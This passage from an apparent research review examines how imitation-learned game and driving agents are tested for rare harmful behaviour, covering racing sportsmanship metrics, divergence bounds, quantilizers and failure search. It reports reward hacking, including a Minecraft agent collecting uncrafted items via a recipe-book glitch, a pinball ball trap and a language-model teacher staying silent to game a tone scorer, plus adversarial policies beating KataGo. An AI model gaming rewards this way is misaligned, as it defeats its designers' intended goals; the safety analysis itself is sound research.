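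In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write the reward functions, telling it only that the agent should win races, obey standard racing rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model, which can interpret video, compared the agents and chose the best, and one of the researchers commented on that agent before the next round.

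Ma and colleagues used contact time and time off the track in place of human judges. They added time off the track because some agents took illegal shortcuts. They trained five Sophy agents and set the limit for each measure at the highest value among them. They ranked any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

| How the system worked | Runs within both limits | Runs that finished higher than Sophy |
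|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, comments from a model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The five Sophy agents all pass by definition, but a sixth might not. If all six were equally likely to have the most contact, the sixth would exceed the contact limit one time in six, and the same reasoning applies to the limit on time off the track. The sixth would therefore fail between 17% and 33% of the time, so on average about seven or eight of ten new Sophy agents would pass. By that standard, ten passes out of ten is a good result, and eight is about what Sophy would achieve. The drop to three without human comments suggests that having a person watch the agents still mattered for their conduct.

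Ma and colleagues also checked how well the video model's preferences matched people's. Ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents and agreed with each other 78.5% of the time. The model agreed with them nearly as often, 74.1% of the time. But each comparison covered success and sportsmanship together. People may agree that one agent is faster and still disagree about whether a pass was fair, so these figures don't show how well the model judges fairness.

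### What contact time misses

Suppose four incidents happen in a race:

| What happens | Contact time | Who is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| The agent brakes normally and the car behind runs into it and pushes it along | 0.8 s | the other driver |
| The agent and a rival rub doors while leaving a corner, and both continue | 0.5 s | probably nobody |
| The agent taps a rival's rear corner in a bend, and the rival spins off | 0.1 s | the agent |
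| The agent swerves in front of a rival several times, and the rival has to brake hard | 0 s | the agent |

Contact time is highest for the incident in which the agent did nothing wrong and zero for the swerving, which breaks the one-motion rule. A steward would probably rank the four incidents in the opposite order. Counting only collisions in which the agent hits a car in front, as the traffic tests did, would clear the agent in the first incident but still not count the swerving.

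Time off the track also depends on how the designers define it. In the 2021 matches, the game counted a car as off the track when at least three tyres were out of bounds, but under the instructions for the 2025 reward-writing system, one tyre was enough. Wurman told Digital Trends that Sophy sometimes drove with two tyres on the grass, which was allowed but not quite what someone could do in a real race car. When the agent went into Gran Turismo 7, the team encouraged it to stay between the lines, because the game's developer wanted it to set an extremely good example.

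Both projects measured contact among the game's built-in drivers, who may brake and defend differently from people. Wurman and colleagues point out that if a person brakes slightly earlier than expected, an agent that hasn't learned to allow for this will run into the back of them. Lee and colleagues also trained their agent only against built-in drivers. Sophy's developers had found that such training made agents too aggressive towards other opponents, so a low contact time in these tests is weak evidence that the agent would race fairly with people.

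### Writing sportsmanship as logic

Huang and colleagues tried to write rules that a program can check directly. They define a defender as blocking an attacker when it is ahead and the sideways distance between the cars is no more than one car width, or 1.8 metres. Call this B. The defender breaks the one-motion rule if there are four moments, in order, at which the values are

not B, B, not B, B.

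The attacker was clear, then blocked, then clear, then blocked again. The enough-space rule applies when the attacker is within a car width of the track edge, is more than 1.5 metres per second faster than the defender, and is not yet blocked. The defender breaks the rule if it later blocks the attacker.

The drivers in this study are planning programs that search through possible moves, and they learned nothing from human recordings. The researchers simulated an attacker and a slower defender from 50 random starting arrangements, varying which of them knew the rule. These are the results for the one-motion rule on a straight track:

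| Who knows the rule | Defender's violation rate | Attacker's average lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4% | −2.1 m |
| Only the attacker | 94% | −2.1 m |
| Only the defender | 0% | −2.1 m |
| Both | 0% | +4.3 m |

On average, the attacker got past only when both drivers knew that a second block was illegal. An attacker that didn't know this stayed behind after the first block.

A low violation rate can mean that the agent is fair or that no opponent gave it a reason to be unfair. In the first two rows, the defender doesn't take the rule into account and can swerve any number of times. It breaks the rule in only 4% of cases when the attacker doesn't try to pass a second time, but in 94% when the attacker does. Tests should therefore include opponents who attack, hesitate and make mistakes.

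Defenders who knew the rule always kept to it, partly because of the size of the penalty. The penalty for breaking the rule was equivalent to losing 15 metres, while blocking twice improved the average result by only about 6.4 metres (from 4.3 behind to 2.1 ahead). With a penalty of 3 metres, a defender might well have blocked a second time.

The formula can also record a violation against a defender who did nothing wrong. If the defender drives perfectly straight while the attacker twice pulls out and drops back in behind, the attacker goes from clear to blocked twice, which counts as a violation. This happens because the formula checks the cars' relative positions but not which car moved. Adding a condition that the defender must have steered would fix this case, but someone would then have to decide how much steering counts. Both rules also apply only to the defender, so they would not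 penalise an attacker who pushed the defender off the track.

### Typical conduct and acceptable conduct

An agent's conduct is typical if it does things about as often as people do, and acceptable if it meets the standard that people set for each other. Lee and colleagues' limit tests for typical conduct, since it allows the agent about as much contact as a champion had in a bad race. Stewards judge whether conduct is acceptable, and they can penalise a champion too, as happened in both of Sophy's matches.

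An agent can meet either standard without meeting the other. On two of the three tracks, Sophy's lap times were faster than those of any human in the comparison. That is not typical of human drivers, but a steward has no reason to penalise it. The early agent that pulled over to let everyone past was safe, but it would be a dull opponent, and no racing driver behaves that way.

Agents that imitate players copy both their courteous and discourteous behavior. The chess program Allie learned from recorded games when to resign, but a racing agent trained the same way would also copy players who push rivals off the road.

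Copying the average player could even spread bad manners more widely. Suppose one player in 20 shoves a rival at every overtake and the others never do. People then meet a shover in 5% of their races. Now suppose a developer trains a policy by behaviour cloning on everyone's recordings, and the policy sees only the current situation. It will shove in 5% of its overtakes, exactly the human average. In a race with 20 overtakes, it will shove somebody at least once with probability

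1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

This agent would match people's statistics for single overtakes perfectly, but it would shove at least once in nearly two thirds of its races. A policy that could take account of its own earlier overtakes might learn that some drivers always shove and most never do. It would then shove in about 5% of races, which is typical of people but still not acceptable.

Developers could train only on courteous drivers, much as Cornelisse and colleagues took their 30 minutes of driving from an expert. Someone would still have to decide which recordings to leave out, and contact time has the same problems here. Removing every race with contact would exclude drivers whom somebody else hit and keep those who swerve to block without touching anyone. It would also leave the agent with no examples of how a considerate driver behaves after an accidental bump.

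## Does average resemblance limit what the agent does in rare situations?

The racing agent that copied the average player shoved no more often per overtake than people do, but it shoved someone in most of its races. Acts that people hardly ever commit are a harder problem, because an agent can commit them thousands of times as often as people do while its overall behaviour stays almost the same as theirs.

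Suppose the best possible classifier is right only 51% of the time when telling an agent's episodes from people's. The identity for the best classifier then gives a total variation distance of 2 × 0.51 − 1 = 0.02. The agent's probability of doing something can exceed people's by up to that distance. If people burn down another player's house in one Minecraft episode in a million, the agent could do so in up to 0.000001 + 0.02, or about 2%, of its episodes.

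In that case, a classifier that labels an episode "agent" if a house burns and "human" otherwise would be right for nearly all human episodes and about 2% of the agent's, for an average accuracy of 51%. On a server with 1,000 episodes a day, people would burn down about one house every three years, while the agent would burn down 20 a day.

The distance would have to be at most 0.000009 to guarantee that the agent burns houses in no more than one episode in 100,000, which is still ten times the human rate. The best classifier would then be right 50.00045% of the time. None of the tests described so far could measure accuracy that precisely.

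### What each KL divergence allows

Behaviour cloning minimises the KL divergence from human to agent, which barely increases if the agent occasionally does something people never do. Burning a house in 1% of episodes adds only about 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), as with the agent that attacked a villager on one evening in a hundred.

Over an episode of 1,000 actions, that comes to 0.00001 nats per action. Maia-2's improvement in perplexity over the original Maia equals ln(4.67/4.07), or about 0.14 nats per move, which is roughly 14,000 times as large. So a developer who watched only the training objective would hardly notice whether the agent burns houses.

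The divergence from agent to human is a better safety measure, since here it would be infinite. But it is a loose limit on things that people do very rarely. If people commit an act with probability p and the divergence is D, the agent's probability q can be as high as the value that solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)] = D.

If p is one in a million and D is 0.1 nats, q is about 0.012. The first term is 0.012 × ln 12,000 = 0.113, and the second is about −0.012. So an agent only 0.1 nats from people could burn houses in 1.2% of its episodes, 12,000 times as often as people do.

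| Limit on the difference from people, per episode | Highest possible rate of a one-in-a-million act |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of 0.02 | 2% |
| KL, human to agent, of 0.01 nats | 1% |
| KL, agent to human, of 0.01 nats | 0.16% |
| KL, agent to human, of 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| KL, agent to human, of 0.000014 nats | 0.001% |
| Nothing more than ten times as likely as under people | 0.001% |

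Nobody could verify a divergence as small as 0.000014 nats from recordings, because calculating it requires knowing how likely people are to do whatever the agent does. A few thousand recorded games aren't enough to tell whether people burn houses once in a million episodes or never, and if they never do, the divergence is infinite.

### Small errors on recordings can grow in a rollout

These calculations assume that someone has compared whole episodes. Behaviour cloning measures errors only in recorded situations, but the agent can drift into others. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies how bad this drift can get when the agent chooses a continuous quantity, such as a steering angle, rather than which of several keys to press.

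Earlier proofs showed that with discrete actions, the error in a rollout grows at most polynomially with its length, for example quadratically. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that with continuous actions it can grow exponentially if both the expert and the imitator always choose a single action that varies smoothly with the situation. This can happen even in a system that settles by itself after a disturbance. If an error grows by 1% per step, a car that starts one millimetre off course is 21 metres off after 1,000 steps. Doubling the number of steps squares the factor by which the error has grown, whereas under quadratic growth the error would only quadruple.

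The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own expert. The recordings aren't enough to determine which world the learner is in, and imitating the expert's corrections from one world can make the other unstable. In a simulation of such a case, a policy that did nothing ended with a smaller error than any learned policy, because the system was stable when left alone.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that agents did better when they committed to several actions at a time, as NitroGen does, or used a diffusion model. They found that recordings covering a wide enough range of situations help too. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential growth in errors. The result matters most for driving and robots. The problem is milder for the Video PreTraining agent, because Baker and colleagues let it choose from only 11 preset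 mouse movements along each axis.

### Limiting how much likelier an act can become

The last row of the table limits the ratio of any act's probability under the agent to its probability under people. If the limit is ten, an act with a one-in-a-million probability under people has at most a one-in-100,000 probability under the agent. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent with this property and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrates the problem quantilizers address with a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

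A quantilizer ranks the actions people take by reward, then picks one at random from the top fraction q, with each action weighted by how often people take it. If people take action a with probability D(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most D(a)/q.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded games, and in one of them the player used a glitch to get the highest score. An agent that copies the best game will always use the glitch, while an agent that copies a random game will use it 0.1% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 copies one of the best 100 games at random, so it uses the glitch 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, which is probably safe even though nobody has checked the individual apples.

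The limit also covers harm that nobody thought to include in the reward. If hidden effects are never beneficial, the quantilizer's average hidden harm is at most 1/q times the human average. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that this guarantee can fail when hidden effects can also be arbitrarily good. The hidden benefits of people's actions might offset the hidden harms, and a quantilizer could multiply the harms by ten while losing the benefits.

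Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games, using recordings of human play. In a pinball game, an agent trained only for score learned to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely and kept scoring. Quantilizers did better than reward-trained agents at the designer's intended goal in all three games. They did clearly better than plain imitation in one game, but only at the strictest setting, and did somewhat worse in the other two.

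Carey's agents were also only approximate quantilizers. Each was a network trained by behaviour cloning on the best recordings, so the limit on the ratio applied to the recordings, not to the trained network's behaviour. If the network burns houses in 1% of episodes without having learned this from the recordings, the training objective again changes by only about 0.01 nats.

### A limit on each step is not a limit on the episode

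It also matters whether the limit applies to single actions or to whole episodes. Suppose that in every situation, no action is more than 1.01 times as likely under the agent as under a person. Over 1,000 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become

1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

times as likely, which turns a one-in-a-million sequence into one that happens 2.1% of the time. To keep the ratio for the whole episode below ten, the limit per step would have to be about 1.0023.

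A looser limit fails much sooner. Suppose people turn left or right with equal probability at each of 20 junctions, and the agent may make each turn at most twice as often as people do. The agent can then follow any fixed route through all 20 junctions every time, because that only doubles the probability of each turn from 50% to 100%. People would follow that exact route about once in a million episodes.

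The ratio grows this much only if the agent leans towards the same outcome at nearly every step. If it is slightly too likely to turn left at one junction and slightly too unlikely at the next, the factors partly cancel. A quantilizer that chooses between plans for the whole episode avoids the problem, but someone then has to predict how each plan will turn out.

Any such limit reduces performance. Sophy set faster lap times than any human in the comparison, and a quantilizer based on those drivers' laps could not produce such times. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects such methods to reduce performance too much, because they restrict all of an agent's planning to prevent the small part that is harmful. It prefers training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time, so that the agent doesn't learn elaborate long-term schemes. Such training would do little to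 stop a driving agent from swerving into a car beside it, because the harm comes within a second.

### Asking for help when unsure

Developers have recordings of people but don't know the exact probabilities of people's actions. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2021 deals with this by handing decisions back to the human when its models' predictions differ. Their "preserving unlikeliness" theorem bounds the probability of rare events, and that bound depends on which models count as plausible.

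Each time the human acts, the imitator updates the weight it gives each model. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With a smaller α, more models count as plausible and the imitator is more cautious. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays plausible throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it stays plausible, the imitator is never more likely to take an action itself than the human would be.

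For an event that has probability p when the human acts for t steps, the theorem's limit is approximately

t²s / [x − 3 ln(x/3)]³,

where x = ln(t²s/27p), s = A(24/w + 12)/α³, and A is the number of available actions. The limit falls slowly because p enters only through a logarithm.

If there are 1,000 steps and two actions, and w and α are both 1 (their most favourable values), then s is 72 and the limit for a one-in-a-million event is about 6,900. Since no probability can exceed 1, this limit rules nothing out. It drops below 1 only for events rarer than about one in 10¹⁸⁰. The theorem proves that sufficiently rare events stay unlikely, but developers couldn't use it to certify a game or driving agent.

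The limit also doesn't cover runs in which the true model stops counting as plausible, which can happen with probability up to α/w. To keep that probability below one in a million, α must be less than a millionth of w. Lowering α this far can make the agent ask for help many more times. A second theorem limits the sum, over all time, of the cubed probability of asking, and this limit contains a factor of 1/α³. Lowering α from a hundredth of w to a millionth of w therefore raises the limit by a factor of 10¹².

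The imitator did much better in its toy simulation than these worst-case limits suggest. It recommended restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the recommendations clearly didn't match their tastes. No client left in any of 20 runs. The imitator asked for help roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps. Only about three-eighths of those steps called for a recommendation, so the requests amount to about 4% of the real decisions. However, the true demonstrator was among the imitator's roughly half a million models, as the theorem requires.

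The theorem's other assumption is that the world responds the same way to the human and the imitator. This is reasonable in a single-player game, but less so in an online game where people treat known bots differently. A human also has to be available, which is harder to arrange for a car on a motorway than for a turn-based game, because the car can't wait for an answer.

### When an imitator is trained further for reward

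Developers often train an imitator further with rewards and penalise it for straying from its original behaviour, as the makers of the Diplomacy agents did. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping an agent close to an imitator in this way does not keep its behaviour close to people's.

The penalty limits the divergence from agent to imitator, and imitation limits the divergence from human to imitator, but neither limits the divergence from agent to human. Suppose people never burn houses, but the imitator does so in one episode in 10,000, which adds only 0.0001 nats to the cloning objective. If burning houses earns reward, an agent allowed to diverge from the imitator by 1 nat can do it in about 16% of episodes, and an agent allowed 9.2 nats (ln 10,000) can do it in every episode.

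Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every model of the demonstrator that a computer program could express, giving more weight to shorter programs. For each model of a careful driver, the imitator also considers a model of a driver who behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, such as a purple traffic light, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Recordings made before that event fit both models equally well.

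If the switch takes 20 extra bits of program, the twin gets at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth, of the original's weight. An agent that makes the same switch therefore incurs a total penalty of at most 20 × ln 2, or about 13.9 nats. It can then pursue reward for the rest of its run, however carefully the recorded people drove. More recordings hardly help, because the simplest event still to come gets more complicated extremely slowly as recordings are added.

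Limiting total variation distance instead would be worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the imitation is perfect. So if the reward is wrong in some rare situation, the agent shifts as much probability as the limit allows to the actions that the wrong reward rates highest.

The team tested part of the argument on a language model trained to predict text. The model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies were positive in tone. With a total budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program that scored tone gave an empty reply half marks. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less consistently.

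A budget of 10 nats lets the agent do in every conversation what the imitator does in only one of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent was probably further from people than from the imitator. This supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple behaviour that people don't show. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't confirm the whole theorem, because the language model was not an ideal imitator and the simplicity of silence didn't come from its maximising reward.

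They suggest using the cautious imitator from 2021 as the starting point instead. As long as the true model remains plausible, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does, so an agent that stays close to it also stays close to the human. But nobody has found a practical way to build one for a large model, and the agent would still sometimes need to ask for help.

### A Minecraft agent that collected items it hadn't made

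*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a further-trained version of the Video PreTraining agent learned to click on an item in the game's recipe book and close its inventory before the ingredients had moved into place. A player has no reason to do this, because the item that then appears in the inventory has not been made and cannot be used. The reward program counted it anyway, so the agent collected the reward for a crafting table without having the real table it needed to make a pickaxe.

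This agent was penalised for straying from the imitator, but the penalty was a poor safeguard against new behaviour. Baker and colleagues wanted it to preserve skills such as smelting until the agent reached a point where those skills earned reward. They measured the divergence from the imitator to the agent, a direction that does little to prevent new habits. They also reduced the penalty's weight by 0.05% after every round of training, so it fell from 0.2 to 0.027 over about 4,000 rounds. By design, the agent could eventually maximise reward however much its behaviour had to change. The anchored driving agents of Cornelisse and colleagues use a penalty that measures divergence in the same direction, but its weight is fixed.

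It is unclear how much the glitch hurt the agent's progress. Dharna and colleagues write that it was probably the main reason the agent failed to learn even what it needed for a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues had reported that the agent trained from the same general imitator learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces. Baker's team thought this agent got stuck at smelting iron because the imitator was too unlikely to smelt it.

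The agent did not come to rely on the glitch when its training started from an imitator that had learned specifically from the first few minutes of play. The researchers think this version was already good enough at making real tools to earn more reward by using them. Better imitation can therefore keep an agent from adopting an exploit, but here that depended on real tools earning more reward than the glitch. If the reward program had given reward for unlimited fake items, this agent might have learned the exploit too.

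### Would real errors be this bad?

The calculations above are worst cases because they assume that the whole difference between the agent and people consists of one harmful act. Nothing in plain behaviour cloning pushes errors towards harm, and a real agent's 2% difference might consist of jerky camera movements, long pauses and a slight preference for one side of a tree. Burning down a house also takes many coordinated steps, and random slips are unlikely to produce them all in the right order. The Video PreTraining agent did kill a villager, but in a scene that Jucys and colleagues had constructed to confuse it.

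This is a good reply for harmful acts that require a plan, as long as nobody has trained the agent further with rewards. It is weaker for driving, where one badly timed movement can cause a crash. Of the driving agents that Cornelisse and colleagues compared, SMART had the highest realism score but also collided most often.

Mild errors can also be large compared with a very small human rate. Suppose people do a harmful act 1 time in a million, and an agent's total variation distance of 0.02 comes from doing 1,000 unusual things too often, each by the same amount. If the harmful act is one of those things, the agent does it an extra 0.02/1,000, or 20 in a million, for a total of 21 in a million. That is 21 times the human rate. If the agent's rate for every act were instead within 10% of the human rate, it would do the harmful act at most 1.1 times in a million. The agent's rate of rare harmful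 acts therefore depends on whether its errors shrink along with the human probability or stay at some fixed small size.

Researchers could find out by taking the episodes that a classifier most confidently attributes to the agent and asking people how harmful the differences from human behavior are. If nearly all the differences are pauses and odd camera movements, the worst case becomes less plausible, although a sample of a few hundred episodes would miss very rare acts.

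Testers could also put the policy in situations where harm is one action away, such as holding a sword beside a villager, and read off the probability it gives to attacking. This can reveal a risk of one in 10,000 without waiting for the attack to happen. For harm that takes several steps, they would need rollouts from unusual starting points, and the rarer the harm has to be, the more runs they would need. Repeating the tests on several separately trained copies would show whether an error was a fluke of one training run. Anyone who then trained the agent for reward would have to test it again.

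Some developers might forbid any action with a probability below, say, 1%. This prevents random slips, but it wouldn't have saved the villager if the policy mistook him for a tree and gave hitting him a high probability. It would also remove rare actions that people need in emergencies, such as braking as hard as possible.

### People are not always a safe standard

An agent that responds to every situation exactly as people do could still do harm more often than they do, because it may meet the situations that lead to harm more often. Suppose a certain kind of quarrel breaks out in one episode in 10,000, and one person in 100 responds to it by burning down a house, so that people burn down a house in one episode in a million. If the agent plays on a server where such quarrels break out in one episode in 100, it will burn down a house in one episode in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

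People's low overall rate of harm can therefore reflect how seldom they get into trouble rather than how well they deal with it. In the chess data that Dziwniel and Lu studied, people's moves worsened their positions more than twice as much on average when they had almost no time left as when they had plenty. A faithful imitator has to copy this decline too. A quantilizer based on people could react even worse than they do. If one person in 100 reacts dangerously in some situation, a limit of ten times the human rate allows the agent to do so one time in ten.

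*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where developers would get a distribution they can trust. Recordings of ordinary play could plausibly provide one for ordinary situations, but they contain few emergencies, and some of the people in those emergencies will have panicked. Baker and colleagues point out that players could use blocks to write offensive messages, but expect this to be too rare in the videos for their agent to copy. They may be right, but rescues and careful emergency stops may also be too rare to copy.

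In some situations, developers may have to choose the agent's behavior themselves rather than have it copy people. Suppose most drivers swerve when a deer runs into the road, but braking in a straight line is safer. A car that always braked in a straight line would handle the deer more safely than the drivers it learned from, but would score worse on a test of how closely it matches them.

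## How can rare behaviour be tested?

A developer who wants a car to brake in a straight line when a deer runs into the road has to test for an event that rarely happens. The simplest test is to run the agent many times in ordinary conditions and count its failures. If each episode independently fails with probability p, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

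To show that a Minecraft agent burns down houses in at most one episode in a million, a developer needs about three million episodes without a fire. At ten minutes each, that is 57 years of play. One failure in n episodes raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need 4.7 million episodes in total. The episodes must also be independent samples of the situations the agent will face. Three million runs on the same ten maps are weak evidence of how the agent behaves on other maps.

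*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they had no more crash deaths per mile than the US average, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

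Even that estimate is optimistic, because a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Measuring such a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025. Even if there had been no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is still above the human rate. Injury rates are much easier to test because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. The calculation also assumes that the software stayed the same, but miles driven with older versions are only indirect evidence about the current one.

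### Testing dangerous situations more often

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of a car on one trip in 10,000, and the car hits 1% of these pedestrians but never crashes otherwise. It then crashes on one trip in a million, so a tester would need about 50 million ordinary trips to see 50 crashes.

In a simulator, the tester can make a pedestrian step out on half of all trips. About 10,000 trips will then produce 50 crashes. To correct for the extra pedestrians, the tester gives each crash the weight

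w = P(x)/q(x) = 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002,

where P(x) is the probability of situation x in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability in the test. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in a million, from 5,000 times fewer trips. This method is importance sampling.

A test can measure a car's crash rate accurately only if it includes every kind of situation in which the car might crash. Suppose a car crashes on one trip in a million from other causes and also hits one deer in ten, and a deer appears on one trip in 20,000. The true crash rate is then six in a million, but a test without deer will give one in a million. If the test includes deer but very rarely, the estimate is correct on average, but most tests will contain no deer crash and give too low a figure.

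The tester also has to know P. If pedestrians really step out on one trip in 2,000, every weight in the example is a fifth of what it should be, and so is the estimated crash rate.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose the dangerous situations. Most simulated cars drive normally, but at certain moments the network sets the probability that the car posing the greatest risk will make a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data is irrelevant to them. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded every time step without a serious crash risk and joined up the rest. In a related task, where a network learned to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.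 The network learned from the remaining data, while one trained on all the data made no progress.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in six million ordinary runs. Estimating that rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs with the trained traffic, about 2,100 times fewer than the 190 million that ordinary testing would have taken. The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, with simulated traffic around it. The car used Autoware, an open-source driving system with programmed planning rules rather than a policy cloned from people. The tests reached the same precision after 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, about 100,000 times fewer than ordinary testing would need. These counts exclude the training, which took place beforehand in digital copies of the tracks.

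In one of their own experiments, the final test underestimated the crash rate when the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, instead of traffic controlled by a fixed policy. A tester without ordinary runs for comparison might have believed the lower figure.

### Where does the human crash rate come from?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased because, on average, they match what ordinary testing in the same traffic model would give. Their accuracy therefore depends on how realistic that model is. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular traffic simulators still control other drivers with simple rules or by replaying recordings.

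*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator that aims to reproduce human crashes as well as ordinary driving. It covers a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and can run for an hour at a time, whereas the Waymo realism score uses eight-second scenes. The network that drives the simulated cars learned by imitating recorded ones, and a classifier was trained alongside it to distinguish simulated driving from recorded driving.

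Yan and colleagues' first network drove realistically in ordinary conditions but crashed far too often. This is direct evidence that an imitator can match people's ordinary behaviour and still be much more dangerous than people. Yan and colleagues therefore added a second network that moves cars apart when they are about to collide, which reduced the error in the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

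To keep some crashes, the simulator leaves the second network out with a set probability. Yan and colleagues adjusted this probability until the crash rate was right:

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate.

If the simulator let 10% of predicted crashes happen and produced four times too many crashes, that probability would be lowered to 2.5%. The simulator's final rate was 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality.

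The researchers tuned the simulator to match the real crash rate and mix of crash types, so the matching crash rate doesn't show that the imitator learned how often people crash. The severity of the crashes and the distances between cars in near misses also came close to the real figures, and these are better evidence because nobody tuned them directly.

The human reference also has weaknesses. It covers a single roundabout, which has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. The real figures for crash types and severity come from police reports from 2016 to 2020, which omit unreported crashes. Kalra and Paddock give national rates of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and an estimated 382 including unreported ones. The simulator counts any overlap between two cars' outlines as a crash. If the real crash rate also includes only reported crashes, a simulator tuned to match it may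 produce about half as many crashes as it should.

Crash rates also vary by chance. A rate based on 100 crashes would have a 95% interval of about 20% either way, much wider than the 3% gap between the simulated and real rates. Yan and colleagues also point out that people may drive differently around a self-driving car, which recordings of only human drivers can't show.

### Searching for failures

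To fix failures rather than count them, a developer can look for situations where the agent is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) did this for two kinds of agent trained by reward: agents that drove a simulated car and agents that kept a humanoid body upright. The final humanoid agents fell about once in 110,000 episodes, too rarely for a program to learn what made them fall.

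Uesato and colleagues used failures recorded during training, when the agents failed much more often than their final versions. They taught a network to predict from these failures how likely an agent was to fail from a given start. They then generated many possible starts, ran the final agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. In driving, the search typically found a failure after 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. In the humanoid task, it typically took 33 episodes, compared with 110,000.

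The method assumes that weaker versions of an agent fail in similar ways to the final one. This is plausible for falling over, but less so for something an agent learns late in training. For example, the Minecraft agent learned to collect items it hadn't made, and testing versions saved before then would not have revealed this behaviour.

Researchers can also search for failures by training an opponent to cause them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs to play against KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is stronger than any human player. Their programs won more than 97% of games by luring KataGo into serious blunders rather than by playing Go well. People could learn the method and beat KataGo too. KataGo would almost never have lost to a person playing normally, so ordinary games would have shown little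 sign of the weakness.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, including training against earlier attacks and changing the network's design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Developers who test a repaired agent only against the old attacks can therefore think they have fixed a weakness that is still there.

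None of the recent studies of imitation-trained agents described above reports a search that uses earlier failures to choose new tests. The closest is the test by Cornelisse and colleagues in 200 difficult traffic scenes, but they chose those scenes by a fixed rule that didn't consider where the agents had failed.

Many imitation-trained policies should be easier to search than the agents in these older studies, because they output a probability for every action. For example, changing a villager's clothes might raise the probability that the agent attacks the villager from one in a million to one in 10,000. A search that uses these probabilities can detect the increase and try similar changes, even if a thousand runs pass without an attack. If it used only a record of whether the agent attacked, those runs would all look the same.

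### What if the search finds nothing?

An unsuccessful search shows only that the method didn't find a failure in that many runs. The rule of three can't be used to get an upper limit on the failure rate from such a search, because it assumes that the tester drew situations at random from those the agent will face.

Importance sampling can give an upper limit on the crash rate, but the limit is often looser than people might expect. Suppose the car in the pedestrian example completes all 10,000 simulated trips without a crash. From the 5,000 trips with a pedestrian, the tester can conclude that the car hits at most 3/5,000, or 0.06%, of pedestrians who step out. Pedestrians step out on only one trip in 10,000, so hitting them adds at most six crashes per 100 million trips.

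The other 5,000 trips also give a limit of 0.06%, but they represent nearly all real driving, so the limit on the car's overall crash rate is about 600 in a million. If the tester had used 10,000 ordinary trips instead, the overall limit would have been 300 in a million. Testing with more pedestrians gives a much lower limit for pedestrian crashes, but a low overall limit requires separate evidence that the car is safe the rest of the time.

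Testers can also check whether a search would find a failure if there were one. They could train 20 copies of a Minecraft agent, each to attack villagers in a different rare circumstance, then give the copies to a search team that doesn't know the circumstances. If the team finds all 20 faults, its detection rate for faults of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, but if the team misses half the planted faults, its failure to find real ones is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

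### Blocking actions that may be unsafe

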